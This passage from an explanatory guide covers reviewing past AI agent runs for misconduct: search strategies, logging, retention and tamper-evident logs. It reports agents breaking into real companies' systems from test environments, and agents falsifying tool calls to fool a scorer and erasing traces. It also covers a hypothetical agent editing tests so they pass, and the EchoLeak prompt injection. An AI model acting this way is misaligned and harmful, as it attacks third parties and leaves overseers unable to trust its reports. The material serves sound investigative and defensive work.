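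Anthropic says it already knew of all four incidents when it began scanning 481 million transcripts, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents that scan as necessary to find them. The January incident had gone unnoticed because its transcript was missing from the July search, and Anthropic identified it once it scanned the missing set. A complete list of runs would probably have helped Anthropic find it in July, but a more careful reading of the transcripts it did search would not have. Because of the omission, the organizations affected in January heard about the incident later than the others, and Anthropic went on to search about 3,400 times as many transcripts as it had in July.

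Choosing the July population by whether Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet was also risky in principle. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that these exercises were online, and the same kind of mistake could leave relevant runs out of the search. Labels on stored data can be wrong too. In 2026, METR discovered that a database meant only for less sensitive test results also contained some sensitive ones. It is safer to start with every run in the billing or scheduling records and remove a run only for a stated reason that someone has checked.

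Four incidents are too few to show how many others the wider search's two screens might have missed. The first screen checked only for internet access, so the search can't show whether Claude edited tests or sabotaged code in the 472 million transcripts that this screen set aside.

### One supplier, several developers

The four incidents involved four different Claude models. If Anthropic had searched only Mythos 5's runs, it would have found one of the seven bad runs. All seven took place in environments built by the same supplier, so searching by supplier would have covered them all.

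Reviewers can also use details of the environments to narrow the search. In three of the four incidents, the agent had trouble reaching the machine it was supposed to attack. Agents often look for another way when a target is offline, so Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm beforehand that each exercise is solvable. A reviewer could start with runs in which the intended target was down, which the environment's own logs may show. The Opus 4.7 incident suggests an even quicker check. Without reading any transcripts, engineers can compare the names of all the fictional companies in a supplier's exercises with real web domains.

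Incidents also occurred in the same supplier's exercises for other developers. On August 6, Meta said that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular had given one of Meta's models access to the internet, where the model exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Irregular said it was the same issue that Anthropic had disclosed, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Meta promised a report when it finished its investigation.

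Google confirmed three incidents on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that they took place in May, during an exercise whose fictional company again had the same name as a real one. Google's Gemini model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and it stopped when it determined that the companies were real. Google said it had contacted those affected. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant AI companies in late July, which would be about seven weeks before Google's public confirmation.

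METR, which runs many agent tests, wrote at the end of August that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan, and promised a more detailed update soon. METR's list of updates through November 5 did not include one.

These statements are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic said how many runs it searched and roughly how, and later explained what it had missed. The Meta and Google statements that ABC News and Sabin quote describe incidents but not the search behind them. An outsider can't tell whether Google searched all its tests and found three cases, or checked only the runs that Irregular had pointed out. METR's statement is also hard to weigh without knowing which tests METR scanned and what it looked for.

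Searching by supplier would also have missed some important cases. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. The same day, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken harmful actions against real people and organizations. The institute had given those agents internet access on purpose, so a search for faulty isolation would have missed them. Because the institute ran the tests itself, a developer's list should also include tests that outsiders ran on its models.

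Anthropic also looked beyond the supplier's exercises. In August it ran automated monitors over recent internal tests of unreleased models, in cybersecurity and other fields. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none that had led to a break-in outside the test environment. This made it more likely that the break-ins came from a fault specific to one supplier's exercises, although Anthropic's own environments also had problems.

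### An order for reading

After the searches, the reviewers will still have far more transcripts than they can read. A simple way to rank them is to estimate the chance that each run contains misconduct, the loss if it does, and the hours needed to review it.

priority = (chance of misconduct × possible loss) ÷ review time

The result is the amount of expected loss that an hour of reading would uncover, assuming that the reviewer recognizes misconduct when it is there. If time is limited, reading the highest scores first uncovers the most expected loss for the hours available, at least when no single run takes up a large part of them. Here is an example with invented numbers, with losses in thousands of dollars:

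| Group | Runs | Chance of misconduct | Possible loss | Hours per run | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production deployments | 50 | 1% | 1,000 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Runs in the faulty environment | 200 | 5% | 20 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Routine runs | 20,000 | 0.01% | 5 | 0.2 | 0.0025 |

A production deployment is a run whose output went into the company's live systems. Each one carries a 1% chance of a $1,000,000 loss and takes four hours to review, so the expected loss is $10,000, or $2,500 per hour of review. A run in the faulty environment is five times as likely to be bad and takes a quarter of the time to review, but its expected loss is only $1,000 per hour of review because a bad run there would do much less damage. A reviewer who considered only the chance of misconduct would wrongly start with the runs in the faulty environment.

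Reading the 250 runs in the top two groups would take 400 hours and cover about $700,000 of the $710,000 in expected losses. Reading the routine runs would take another 4,000 hours and cover about $2.50 in expected losses per hour, far less than it costs to employ a reviewer. The score can therefore also help reviewers decide when to stop.

The three inputs will mostly be rough estimates. The chance of misconduct depends on how much a run has in common with confirmed cases and on whether an automated search flagged it. The possible loss should count only harm that the company can still prevent or repair. For example, a run that introduced a flaw still producing wrong invoices should be read early, while one that produced a bad report everyone has thrown away can wait.

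Review time varies greatly between runs, and good indicators move a run up the list by making it quicker to check. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work by the model. In one Opus 4.7 transcript, the model first discovered the real company's system at its 1,816th action. Someone reading from the beginning would have taken a long time to reach that passage, but a search for outside web addresses could lead straight to it.

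Errors in some estimates affect the reading order more than errors in others. If the chance of misconduct in the deployments were 0.3% instead of 1%, their priority would fall to 0.75, and the runs in the faulty environment would be read first. A similar error would not move the routine runs up, because their chance of misconduct would have to be 4%, or 400 times the estimate, for their priority to equal that of the runs in the faulty environment.

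Reviewers should update the estimates as they read. Suppose the 5% estimate for the faulty environment rests on about as much evidence as finding one bad run in 20. If the reviewers read 40 more runs and all are clean, the estimate becomes one in 60, or 1.7%, and the priority drops from 1.0 to 0.33. If four of the 40 are bad, it becomes five in 60, or 8.3%, and the priority rises to 1.7. Once the agent has misbehaved on a task, other attempts at that task should usually move up the reading order immediately. Four of the seven bad runs in Anthropic's review were attempts at the same exercise, and all four involved attacks on the same company.

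### Why some runs should be chosen at random

Reviewers who follow the scores strictly will read only where they already expect trouble. In the example, they would never read a routine run, so they would never learn whether the 0.01% estimate was right. If the true figure were 1%, there would be 200 bad routine runs with total losses of $1 million, twice the expected loss in the production deployments. The priority of a routine run would be only 0.25, so reading the other groups first would still have been correct. But at $250 an hour, reading the routine runs next could well be worthwhile, in which case the company would have stopped too soon.

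Reading 300 routine runs chosen at random would take 60 hours. If 1% of routine runs were bad, the sample would include at least one bad run about 95% of the time.

Auditors looking for fraud have another reason to choose some items at random. If employees know the auditors check only invoices above $10,000, a dishonest one can submit several false invoices for $9,000 each. International auditing standards therefore require auditors to make part of their work unpredictable. Auditors might test accounts that seem too small or too safe to need checking, run a check at a different time of year, or visit a warehouse without notice.

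The same reasoning applies to an agent that may be sabotaging work. It could have learned from company documents, or from reviewers' comments in the code, what gets reviewed. If the company looks only at production deployments, the agent can put a flaw in a minor tool that a deployment will later rely on. If some runs are selected at random, no run is certain to escape review. A random sample of 300 out of 20,000 runs covers only 1.5% of them, so it would probably miss a single act of sabotage, but the chance of catching the agent would grow with each run it sabotaged.

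If the company sets aside 500 hours for the review, it might spend 400 on the two high-priority groups and 60 on the random sample, and keep 40 for following up on findings. A program should choose the sample, because people asked to choose at random may favor short or recent transcripts. It should draw from the full list, including runs that the automated searches cleared. If a sampled run shows a kind of misbehavior that nobody had thought of, the reviewers should search the whole list for signs of it.

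## What must have been recorded for a review to be possible?

A reviewer can judge only what was recorded at the time. Preserving records quickly saves the ones that exist, but it can't recover details that nobody logged. If the billing company's scaffold had recorded that the agent ran a command but not which command, the reviewers would have to look for edited tests in the code, and they would learn little about how the edits came about.

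An operator therefore has to decide what to log before it knows what it will be looking for. The table lists the records a look-back review relies on and what each could show the billing company about the edited test. A host is the machine an agent works on.

| Record | Question | In the billing case |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and system instructions | What did people ask for, and what did they forbid? | Whether anyone had told the agent to leave tests alone |
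| Model and checkpoint identifier | Which weights produced the behavior? | Which other runs used the same weights |
| Scaffold version and settings | What tools, memory and limits did the agent have? | Whether reviewers can rerun the task under the same conditions |
| Chain of thought | What reasons did the model write down? | Whether it called the test wrong or only inconvenient |
| Tool calls with arguments and raw results | What did the agent do, and what came back? | The failed test, then the change from 10.01 to 10.00 |
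| Exact times | In what order did things happen? | Whether the agent had already read a note about skipping tests |
| Parent and child run identifiers | Which agent started which? | Whether a subagent made the edit, and for which run |
| Human approvals | Who allowed the action, and what did they see? | Whether the engineer saw the edited test or only "all tests passed" |
| Network and host logs | What did the machine do, according to other systems? | Whether the agent reached anything outside its task |
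| File changes | What did each file contain before and after? | Whether the agent edited any other tests |
| Destination of each output | Where is the work now? | Which invoices the faulty code produced |

Several of these are easy to record badly. A model name such as "latest" can refer to one checkpoint in March and another in April. A company that rents a model from another company may receive only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it. Timestamps are useful only if the clocks agree, and some records, such as the OpenAI transcripts, have no timestamps.

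The operator should keep both the raw tool results and a record of what the scaffold passed to the model, because the scaffold may shorten results before the model reads them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages. If the log held only the full messages, the agent would look careless, while reviewers with only the shortened version might never notice that the scaffold caused the failure.

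### One missing field

Suppose one of the 60 runs that changed an expected value took place on April 14, the day the company changed its rounding policy. The agent opened the policy page, wrote "The test doesn't match the policy", and changed 10.01 to 10.00. The agent was right to update the test if the page already showed the new policy, but if it still showed the old one, the agent altered a correct test and gave a false reason.

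The scaffold recorded the tool call that opened the policy page, and its exact time, but not the text it returned. The page gives the date of its last change but not the hour, so the reviewers can't tell which version the agent read. Without knowing that, they can't tell honest work from test-gaming, even though every other record of the run is complete.

### Why public incident reports fall short

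Ezell and colleagues adapted methods that aviation and other safety-critical industries use to investigate accidents. They sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffold. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act, though the term doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

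Investigators need different evidence for each group. To check whether the scaffold was at fault, they need the scaffold's own logs and change history. To check whether the agent was misled, they need the user's prompt and any outside text the agent read. Only logs of the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and details such as times and identifiers help with all three groups.

Transcripts may not contain everything a review needs. Ezell and colleagues note that a browsing agent's log may consist of pictures of web pages, which won't show whether the user or the agent agreed to a site's data policy in an earlier session. They therefore ask developers to record a tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They don't list human approvals or where the output later went, probably because their framework is meant to explain an incident someone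 already knows about. A review of past work needs both records because it also has to find other cases and repair the damage.

Public databases supply very little of the evidence a review needs. The AI Incident Database and a similar OECD monitor draw on news articles. Developers have the logs, but they have little incentive to share some of what they find, and a transcript may contain a customer's private data or the developer's trade secrets.

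In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe what happened. But as Ezell and colleagues note, an outsider can't tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and a record of what Microsoft changed. An operator should therefore not expect to reconstruct its own incident from published accounts of similar ones.

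### What standard logging software leaves out

Many companies log their agents' work with an off-the-shelf library that follows OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end time. Spans can be nested, so a reviewer can see that a run included a model call, which led to a tool call. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the name of each model-call span should give the type of operation and the model requested. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes newer types of span for agents, such as one that records an agent's creation.

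By default, these records include times, model names and the links between operations, but not the text of prompts and responses. In the OpenAI library that Greptime calls the most mature, an engineer has to turn on text capture. An engineer who kept the default settings could later see that the billing agent called a model 40 times between 2:10 and 2:25, but not that it changed 10.01 to 10.00.

One reason for this default is that people may type sensitive information into prompts. For this reason among others, an early version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required any library that captured prompts to let users turn the capture off. This makes sense for most engineers, who install these libraries to measure speed and errors. But it becomes a problem when a company assumes that an agent with "logging enabled" has left a transcript.

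The format is also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved its rules for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had the status "Development" and no official release as of August 21. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also tells the makers of existing libraries not to switch to a newer version by default. Two agents in one company may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search written for one could miss every run by the other without producing an error.

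An operator can test its logging setup in an hour by running an agent on a small task that involves one subagent and one failed command, then asking someone who didn't watch the run to reconstruct what happened from the logs alone.

### How long to keep the records

A look-back review needs records from before the case someone noticed, going back to the first run under suspicion. Retention periods are commonly based on how long misbehavior usually takes to come to light, which is too short for such a review.

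retention needed = time from first suspect run to discovery + time needed to stop deletion

If the billing company started using a checkpoint in January and noticed the edited test in October, it would need a little over nine months of transcripts. With six months of retention, it would have lost the transcripts from January to March, including those that could show when the behavior began. Six months would also have been too short for Anthropic, which found its January incident in August.

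A 2023 case shows how much can depend on a single log, and on how long a company keeps its logs. Intruders whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that give people access to their email. The State Department detected them in June 2023 through a log that recorded access to individual messages, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report. Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive license at the time, though it later gave more customers access at no extra charge. Microsoft never established how the intruders had obtained the key, and said that because of its retention policies it had no logs with specific evidence of the theft.

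US federal policy has since moved toward keeping fewer logs. In 2021, memorandum M-21-31 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required federal agencies to keep logs readily available for 12 months, then in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search, for another 18. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded that rule on May 22, 2026. OMB said that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, though other record-keeping rules may require longer.

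The change is visible at cloud.gov, a hosting platform for government agencies. Its *M-21-31 compliance* describes 12 months of active storage followed by 18 months of cold storage, while its *Retention policy* gives the new limits of six months and a year. A log from 14 months ago would have been recoverable under the old arrangement, but the new limits don't guarantee that.

OMB also requires agencies to log enough to determine, among other things, which identity performed an operation, which network addresses it involved, and what was accessed, changed or destroyed. An agency that met every requirement could probably tell which account edited a test file and when. But it might not have the agent's prompt and reasoning, because the memorandum doesn't require agencies to keep them.

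The European Union's AI Act has three articles on logs, all for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 12* (European Commission text) requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal text) requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission text) requires the same of deployers, the organizations that use the systems.

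These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. A system on the market by the date that applies to it generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterward.

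An agent that fixes invoice code would probably not count as high-risk. For systems that do, Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it gives a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. A company could plausibly comply without keeping any chain of thought. The legal minimums for what to log and how long to keep it are therefore a poor guide to what a look-back review needs.

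A better guide to how long to keep a transcript is how long people rely on the work. Code that the agent wrote may still be producing invoices three years later. If someone then finds a flaw in it, the transcript would help show whether the flaw was an accident. The company could keep transcripts of production deployments for as long as the code is in use, and delete those of abandoned experiments much sooner.

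### The case against keeping everything

A full transcript contains whatever people typed and whatever the agent read, which may include customers' addresses, salaries and private messages. Most of the people whose data appears there have nothing to do with any misbehavior, and many don't know that an agent handled it. European data protection law generally forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where that law provides otherwise. A fixed retention period, based on how long suspect runs could go unnoticed, is easier to defend than keeping transcripts indefinitely in case they are needed.

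Companies can also store less by keeping only a digest, or hash, of some texts. If the scaffold had stored a digest of the policy text the agent read in the April 14 case, reviewers could have resolved the case by comparing it with a digest of the current page. But a digest is useful only if someone still has a copy of the text to compare. It can't recover a deleted prompt or show what the model was reasoning about.

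Digests of short values also protect less than they seem to. Anyone who obtains the digest of a six-digit customer number can compute the digests of all one million possible numbers and find the match. A keyed digest prevents this because computing it requires a secret key, which the company should store separately from the digests.

Another objection to logging every raw result is security. When an agent reads a password or key, the scaffold copies it into the log, so a thief who got into the log store might find every password that any agent had ever read. The company can reduce this danger by having a program replace passwords with keyed digests before storage, which still lets reviewers see when two runs used the same password. The program will miss some, so the company should also replace its credentials regularly to make the old ones in the logs useless.

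Few people should have access to the stored logs, and agents doing ordinary work should have none. At the highest level of OMB's rating scale for agency logging, staff get access only when they need it, and retiring old logs requires two approvals.

As of 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored no data. By default, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible when no data is stored, but suggest that strict eligibility rules for these agreements could reduce some incidents, such as misuse. Such rules help with dishonest customers but do much less about an agent that games tests, since screening customers doesn't change the model's weights.

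A customer with such an agreement can still keep its own transcripts. If the provider later discovers a new kind of cheating, it can send the customer a description of what to look for, and the customer can run the search without handing over any data. The contract should set out this arrangement in advance, because the search is possible only if the customer has kept its transcripts.

### What storage would cost

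The amount of storage needed depends mostly on what the operator chooses to keep. Suppose a run makes 100 model calls and its text grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. At about four bytes per token, storing each new piece of text once takes 0.4 megabytes (MB). Many scaffolds resend the whole conversation to the model at every call, and logging every full prompt would take 20 MB. A snapshot of the run's container might take 5 gigabytes (GB). The last column gives the totals for 481 million runs, the number of transcripts in Anthropic's wider search, to show how much storage a very large fleet would need. One terabyte (TB) is 1,000 GB.

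| What the operator stores | Per run | 12,000 runs | 481 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each piece of text once | 0.4 MB | 4.8 GB | 190 TB |
| The full prompt at every call | 20 MB | 240 GB | 9,600 TB |
| A container snapshot | 5 GB | 60 TB | 2.4 million TB |

A typical price for ordinary cloud storage is $0.02 per gigabyte per month. At that price, the billing company would pay about 10 cents a month to keep a year of transcripts and $1,200 a month to keep a snapshot of every container. For the very large fleet, transcripts would cost less than $4,000 a month and snapshots about $48 million a month. These figures leave out network logs, backups and the software that makes records searchable, which can cost much more than the storage. Still, the cost of disk space doesn't justify deleting the billing company's transcripts after 30 days.

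The gap between the first two rows grows with the length of the run. If a run makes ten times as many calls and ends with ten times as much text, storing each piece once takes ten times the space, while storing every prompt in full takes 100 times the space. Scaffolds often cut or summarize a long conversation to make room, so a log that stores each piece once must also record these changes. Otherwise, reviewers can't reconstruct what text the model was given when it acted.

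### Different periods for different records

Since the records differ so much in size and sensitivity, they don't all need the same deletion date. The billing company might keep:

- full transcripts searchable for six months and then archived until at least 18 months after the run, or for as long as the code is in use if the run changed live systems
- container snapshots for two weeks, unless an alert or a reviewer marks the run
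- the list of runs, with identifiers, times, tool names, digests and destinations, for five years

At 2 kilobytes per run, a list of 12,000 runs would take up only 24 MB, and it would contain little personal data if the company left out names and free text. If misbehavior came to light after the transcripts were gone, the list would still show which old runs used the same checkpoint or credentials and where their output went. Reviewers could then inspect that output, although they would have little evidence of why the agent had produced it.

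Once the company discovers misbehavior, a legal hold (a formal order to suspend deletion) should override these periods. Regulators can sometimes require retention too. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to order operators under its supervision to keep the data and documents needed to assess whether they have complied.

The company should limit the hold to the review population and set a date to reconsider it, because keeping everything forever would bring back the privacy problem. The hold should start broad, since reviewers often don't know at first which runs matter, and the company can release records as reviewers rule out connections. Someone also has to test that the hold works, because an automatic cleanup job that nobody remembered to change can keep deleting 33 transcripts a day after the legal department orders that nothing be deleted.

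## How can investigators tell whether the records are complete and unaltered?

The billing company's transcripts may be incomplete or false. The scaffold may never have recorded some of the work, for example if it doesn't log what subagents do. The company may have lost some records, for example through a forgotten cleanup job. Or a record may be false because the agent made a failed test appear in the transcript as a pass.

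A lost transcript often leaves a visible gap, such as a run numbered 4,117 followed by one numbered 4,119, or a file that stops in the middle of a command. A run that the scaffold never logged leaves no gap, so reviewers will find it only by comparing the transcripts with another record, such as the bill for computing time. A false entry can look exactly like a true one. Reviewers may notice that it doesn't fit the rest of the transcript, but if the agent was careful, they will need a record from another system to show that it is false.

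### Testing OpenAI's transcripts against the message board

The best public example of such a comparison is the investigation that Wijk and colleagues published in August 2026, after spending six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board.

The copy of the board contained about 1.2 million entries. Most were pieces of files, which the agents had to split up because each entry could hold only a short text. The investigators matched 1,048,169 entries to 5,855 files and found about 63,000 separate messages among the rest.

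OpenAI's own software produced the transcripts, while the package server stored the board's entries. If an agent posted a message, the message should be on the board and the tool call that posted it should be in a transcript. The investigators used this to estimate how much of the agents' activity they had:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted between July 7 and July 13, leaving out files.
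2. For each message, an AI agent searched every transcript for the tool call that had posted it, and tried other ways of searching if the first failed.
3. If it couldn't find the tool call, it looked for the likely author, using clues such as the name in the message.

The appendix to the investigation gives these results:

| What the search found | Messages |
|---|---|
| The tool call that posted the message | 93 |
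| A likely author, but its transcript ends before the message appeared | 3 |
| The author, but a container reset had erased that part of the transcript | 2 |
| A likely author, but no tool call and no explanation | 1 |
| A likely author of a script that posted the message, but not the moment it did so | 1 |
| No author | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101. The appendix text gives six messages with an author but no tool call, while the table has seven, so one of the figures is off by one, which hardly affects the result. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. The difference comes from agents whose transcripts were incomplete.

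A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. With 93 successes, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%. With one missing author, the interval for the agents' share has a lower bound just under 95%. The investigators also used a separate method to estimate the loss from container resets and got 3% to 4%, which is consistent with the sample.

The investigators needed to start with posts on the board and look for them in the transcripts. If they had started with posts in the transcripts and looked for them on the board, they could have found nearly all of them even with half the transcripts missing.

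An earlier round of the same check had gone much worse. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of the 100 messages they sampled, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search, then repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then searched for every run in the test that mentioned the board's location and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators learned that some agents had falsified their tool calls only after they received this larger set.

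However, the final test can't detect agents that joined the attack without ever using the board. OpenAI chose the larger set by looking for mentions of the board, and the investigators tested it with messages from the same board, so those agents would be absent from both and the test would still give over 95%. Agents had other ways to communicate. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of their unsanctioned communication on the package server, and the investigators found that some agents had also exchanged files through outside services. The investigators' scans suggested that these other channels carried only a small share, but the scanned transcripts came mostly from agents selected for using the board.

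### Missing stretches and missing times

Container resets caused some of the gaps. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the most recent part of its transcript, but anything the agent had posted stayed on the board. Both messages in the reset row of the table came from one agent, which wrote in its chain of thought that it was seeing its own messages but didn't remember sending them.

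Other transcripts ended too early. Three messages appeared about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the transcripts of the agents that wrote them had ended. A program that the agent had left running posted the last one, so at least the container was still active. Reviewers who treat the last line of a transcript as the end of the run could miss hours of activity.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions and gave only an approximate start and end for each run. This wasn't enough to establish which agent had discovered a technique first or which had copied it. The investigators therefore looked for points where an agent had obtained the time from its environment, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the steps between those points evenly. If an agent saw 2:10 at step 40 and 2:20 at step 60, this method would put step 50 at 2:15.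 That estimate would be several minutes too early if step 41 was a test that took nine minutes to run.

To check the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from the others, and repeated this about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But most of these were easy cases, because known times tend to come in clusters. The worst estimate was about nine hours off.

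OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions. For the ten actions where the agent had seen the time, the investigators' figures were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the estimates for them were right to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough for an hour-by-hour history of the attack, but not for deciding which of two agents acted first when they acted a minute apart. In one instance, an agent seemed to have falsified a tool call before the board existed. The investigators think this was an error, possibly in the estimated time.

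### Falsified tool calls

Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, so those transcripts didn't match what had happened. In one, a command that should have printed the word REAL appears with the output SPOOFTEST. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments like this and easy to recognize.

In the reasoning the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive an automated scorer, not people. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way, but OpenAI had never built that check. A false entry still misleads a human reviewer, whoever the agent meant to deceive.

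The investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases, because the more skillfully a transcript is falsified, the more ordinary it looks. The AI classifier that found the 96 cases missed others that the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. An earlier search for deception hadn't picked up any of the falsified tool calls. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, which could have included evidence of tampering.

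There are also reasons to doubt that large-scale falsification went unnoticed. Before the agents could falsify anything, they had to make preparations that were visible in their transcripts. They also shared their progress on the board, where the investigators saw no announcement of anything more ambitious, although the investigators didn't search thoroughly. If some agents had learned to erase all evidence of tampering, the investigators would expect to find a few half-successful attempts too, and they found none. This argument is fairly persuasive for the period up to July 13, when the investigation's evidence ends. It is weaker for the following week, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems.

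A reviewer who finds a falsified tool call should distrust all tool results in that transcript from the first sign that the agent was preparing to falsify, even if later entries look normal. The chain of thought may still be useful, because the agents often wrote openly about falsifying their results, and a search found no cases of agents manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer.

OpenAI and METR seem to disagree about whether agents altered the records. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR's investigators, who hadn't seen that report when they published theirs, say that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors used different logs from the transcripts METR received. OpenAI may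 also have meant that nobody changed the logs after the software wrote them. In that case, the logs would accurately record the text the model received, but that text would be false.

Agents often edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI's software recorded separately. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully rewriting an earlier part of its transcript.

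### What Hugging Face reconstructed from other records

Hugging Face investigated the same attack without OpenAI's transcripts. The agents had taken over a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that belonged to another company's customer and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while stopping the intrusion. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) presents the resulting timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, sorted into about 6,280 groups. Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

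The agents had full control of the sandbox, so they could in principle have altered its logs. Hugging Face therefore compared the actions recorded there with logs from its own platform. If a command appears in the sandbox logs and also left a trace on Hugging Face's servers, the two records together are much better evidence than either alone.

A plain text search would have missed a lot because the agents had encrypted many of their commands and files and split them into pieces. A search for a stolen password or the name of a private dataset could find no match even when the material was there. Hugging Face used AI models to decode most of the encrypted material. OpenAI's investigators had a similar problem with the message board, where more than three-quarters of the files were in one compressed format. They reassembled and decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files. A reviewer at the billing company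 who searches for customers' names should also look for long strings of apparently random characters, decode what they can, and run the search again.

Investigators can use separate records to correct one another, as the two companies' accounts show. Hugging Face's list of actions begins at 2:28 UTC on July 9, while OpenAI's timetable lists agents first running code on the outside sandbox at 8:30. Hugging Face also counts submissions to the sandbox's testing service, which may explain the six-hour difference. An investigator with only OpenAI's timetable might have started the review from too late a point in the events.

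The accounts differ more on who was responsible and why. In its summary, Hugging Face refers to "the agent" and infers that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues, who had transcripts and chains of thought, counted about 700 agents in the attack and concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Hundreds of agents using one base can look like a single intruder from the outside. Hugging Face's logs were good evidence of what happened to its servers but weak evidence of motive.

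People without access to either company's internal logs have since examined what the agents left in public. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* studies more than 500 files from public repositories. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, uses public information to describe many previously unknown behaviors, including agents' attempts to remove traces of their work. This public evidence is a haphazard selection, but outsiders can use it to check parts of the story without relying on OpenAI to choose what they see.

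### Hash chains

Reconstructing events from scattered records is slow, and the billing company may not have an outside sandbox to recover logs from. It can make later reviews easier by keeping a tamper-evident log, which is a record built so that later changes to it can be detected. The simplest kind is a hash chain. The software calculates a digest for each entry from the entry's text and the digest before it:

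digest of entry 40 = hash(text of entry 40 + digest of entry 39)

Suppose the log of a run has 100 entries, and entry 40 says that a test failed. If someone changes "failed" to "passed", the digest of entry 40 no longer matches. Correcting that digest makes the digest of entry 41 wrong, and so on to the end. Anyone with a copy of the original final digest can tell that the log has changed.

An agent that controls the whole log can change entry 40 of 100 and recalculate the last 61 digests, and the new chain will be consistent. The company should therefore send a copy of the latest digest every few minutes to a separate system that the agent can't reach. Investigators could then detect later changes to any entry made before the last copy.

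*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect logs on a machine that is initially trustworthy but that an intruder may later take over. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted server. For each entry, it uses the current key to calculate an authentication code, derives a new key from the old one, and erases the old one. Recovering an old key from a newer one is practically impossible, so an intruder who takes over at entry 5,001 can't forge codes for the first 5,000 entries. The intruder can still delete those entries or write false ones from then on, but the server can detect only the deletions.

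### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inefficient for checking only a few entries. To confirm that the first of a million entries belongs to the chain, a reviewer has to work through all the later ones. With 32-byte digests, that takes about 32 megabytes of data, even if the reviewer receives only the digest of each later entry's text.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining digests in pairs. With eight entries, the software calculates eight digests, combines them into four, then two, then one, called the root. To check entry 3, a reviewer needs the entry itself and three digests from the tree:

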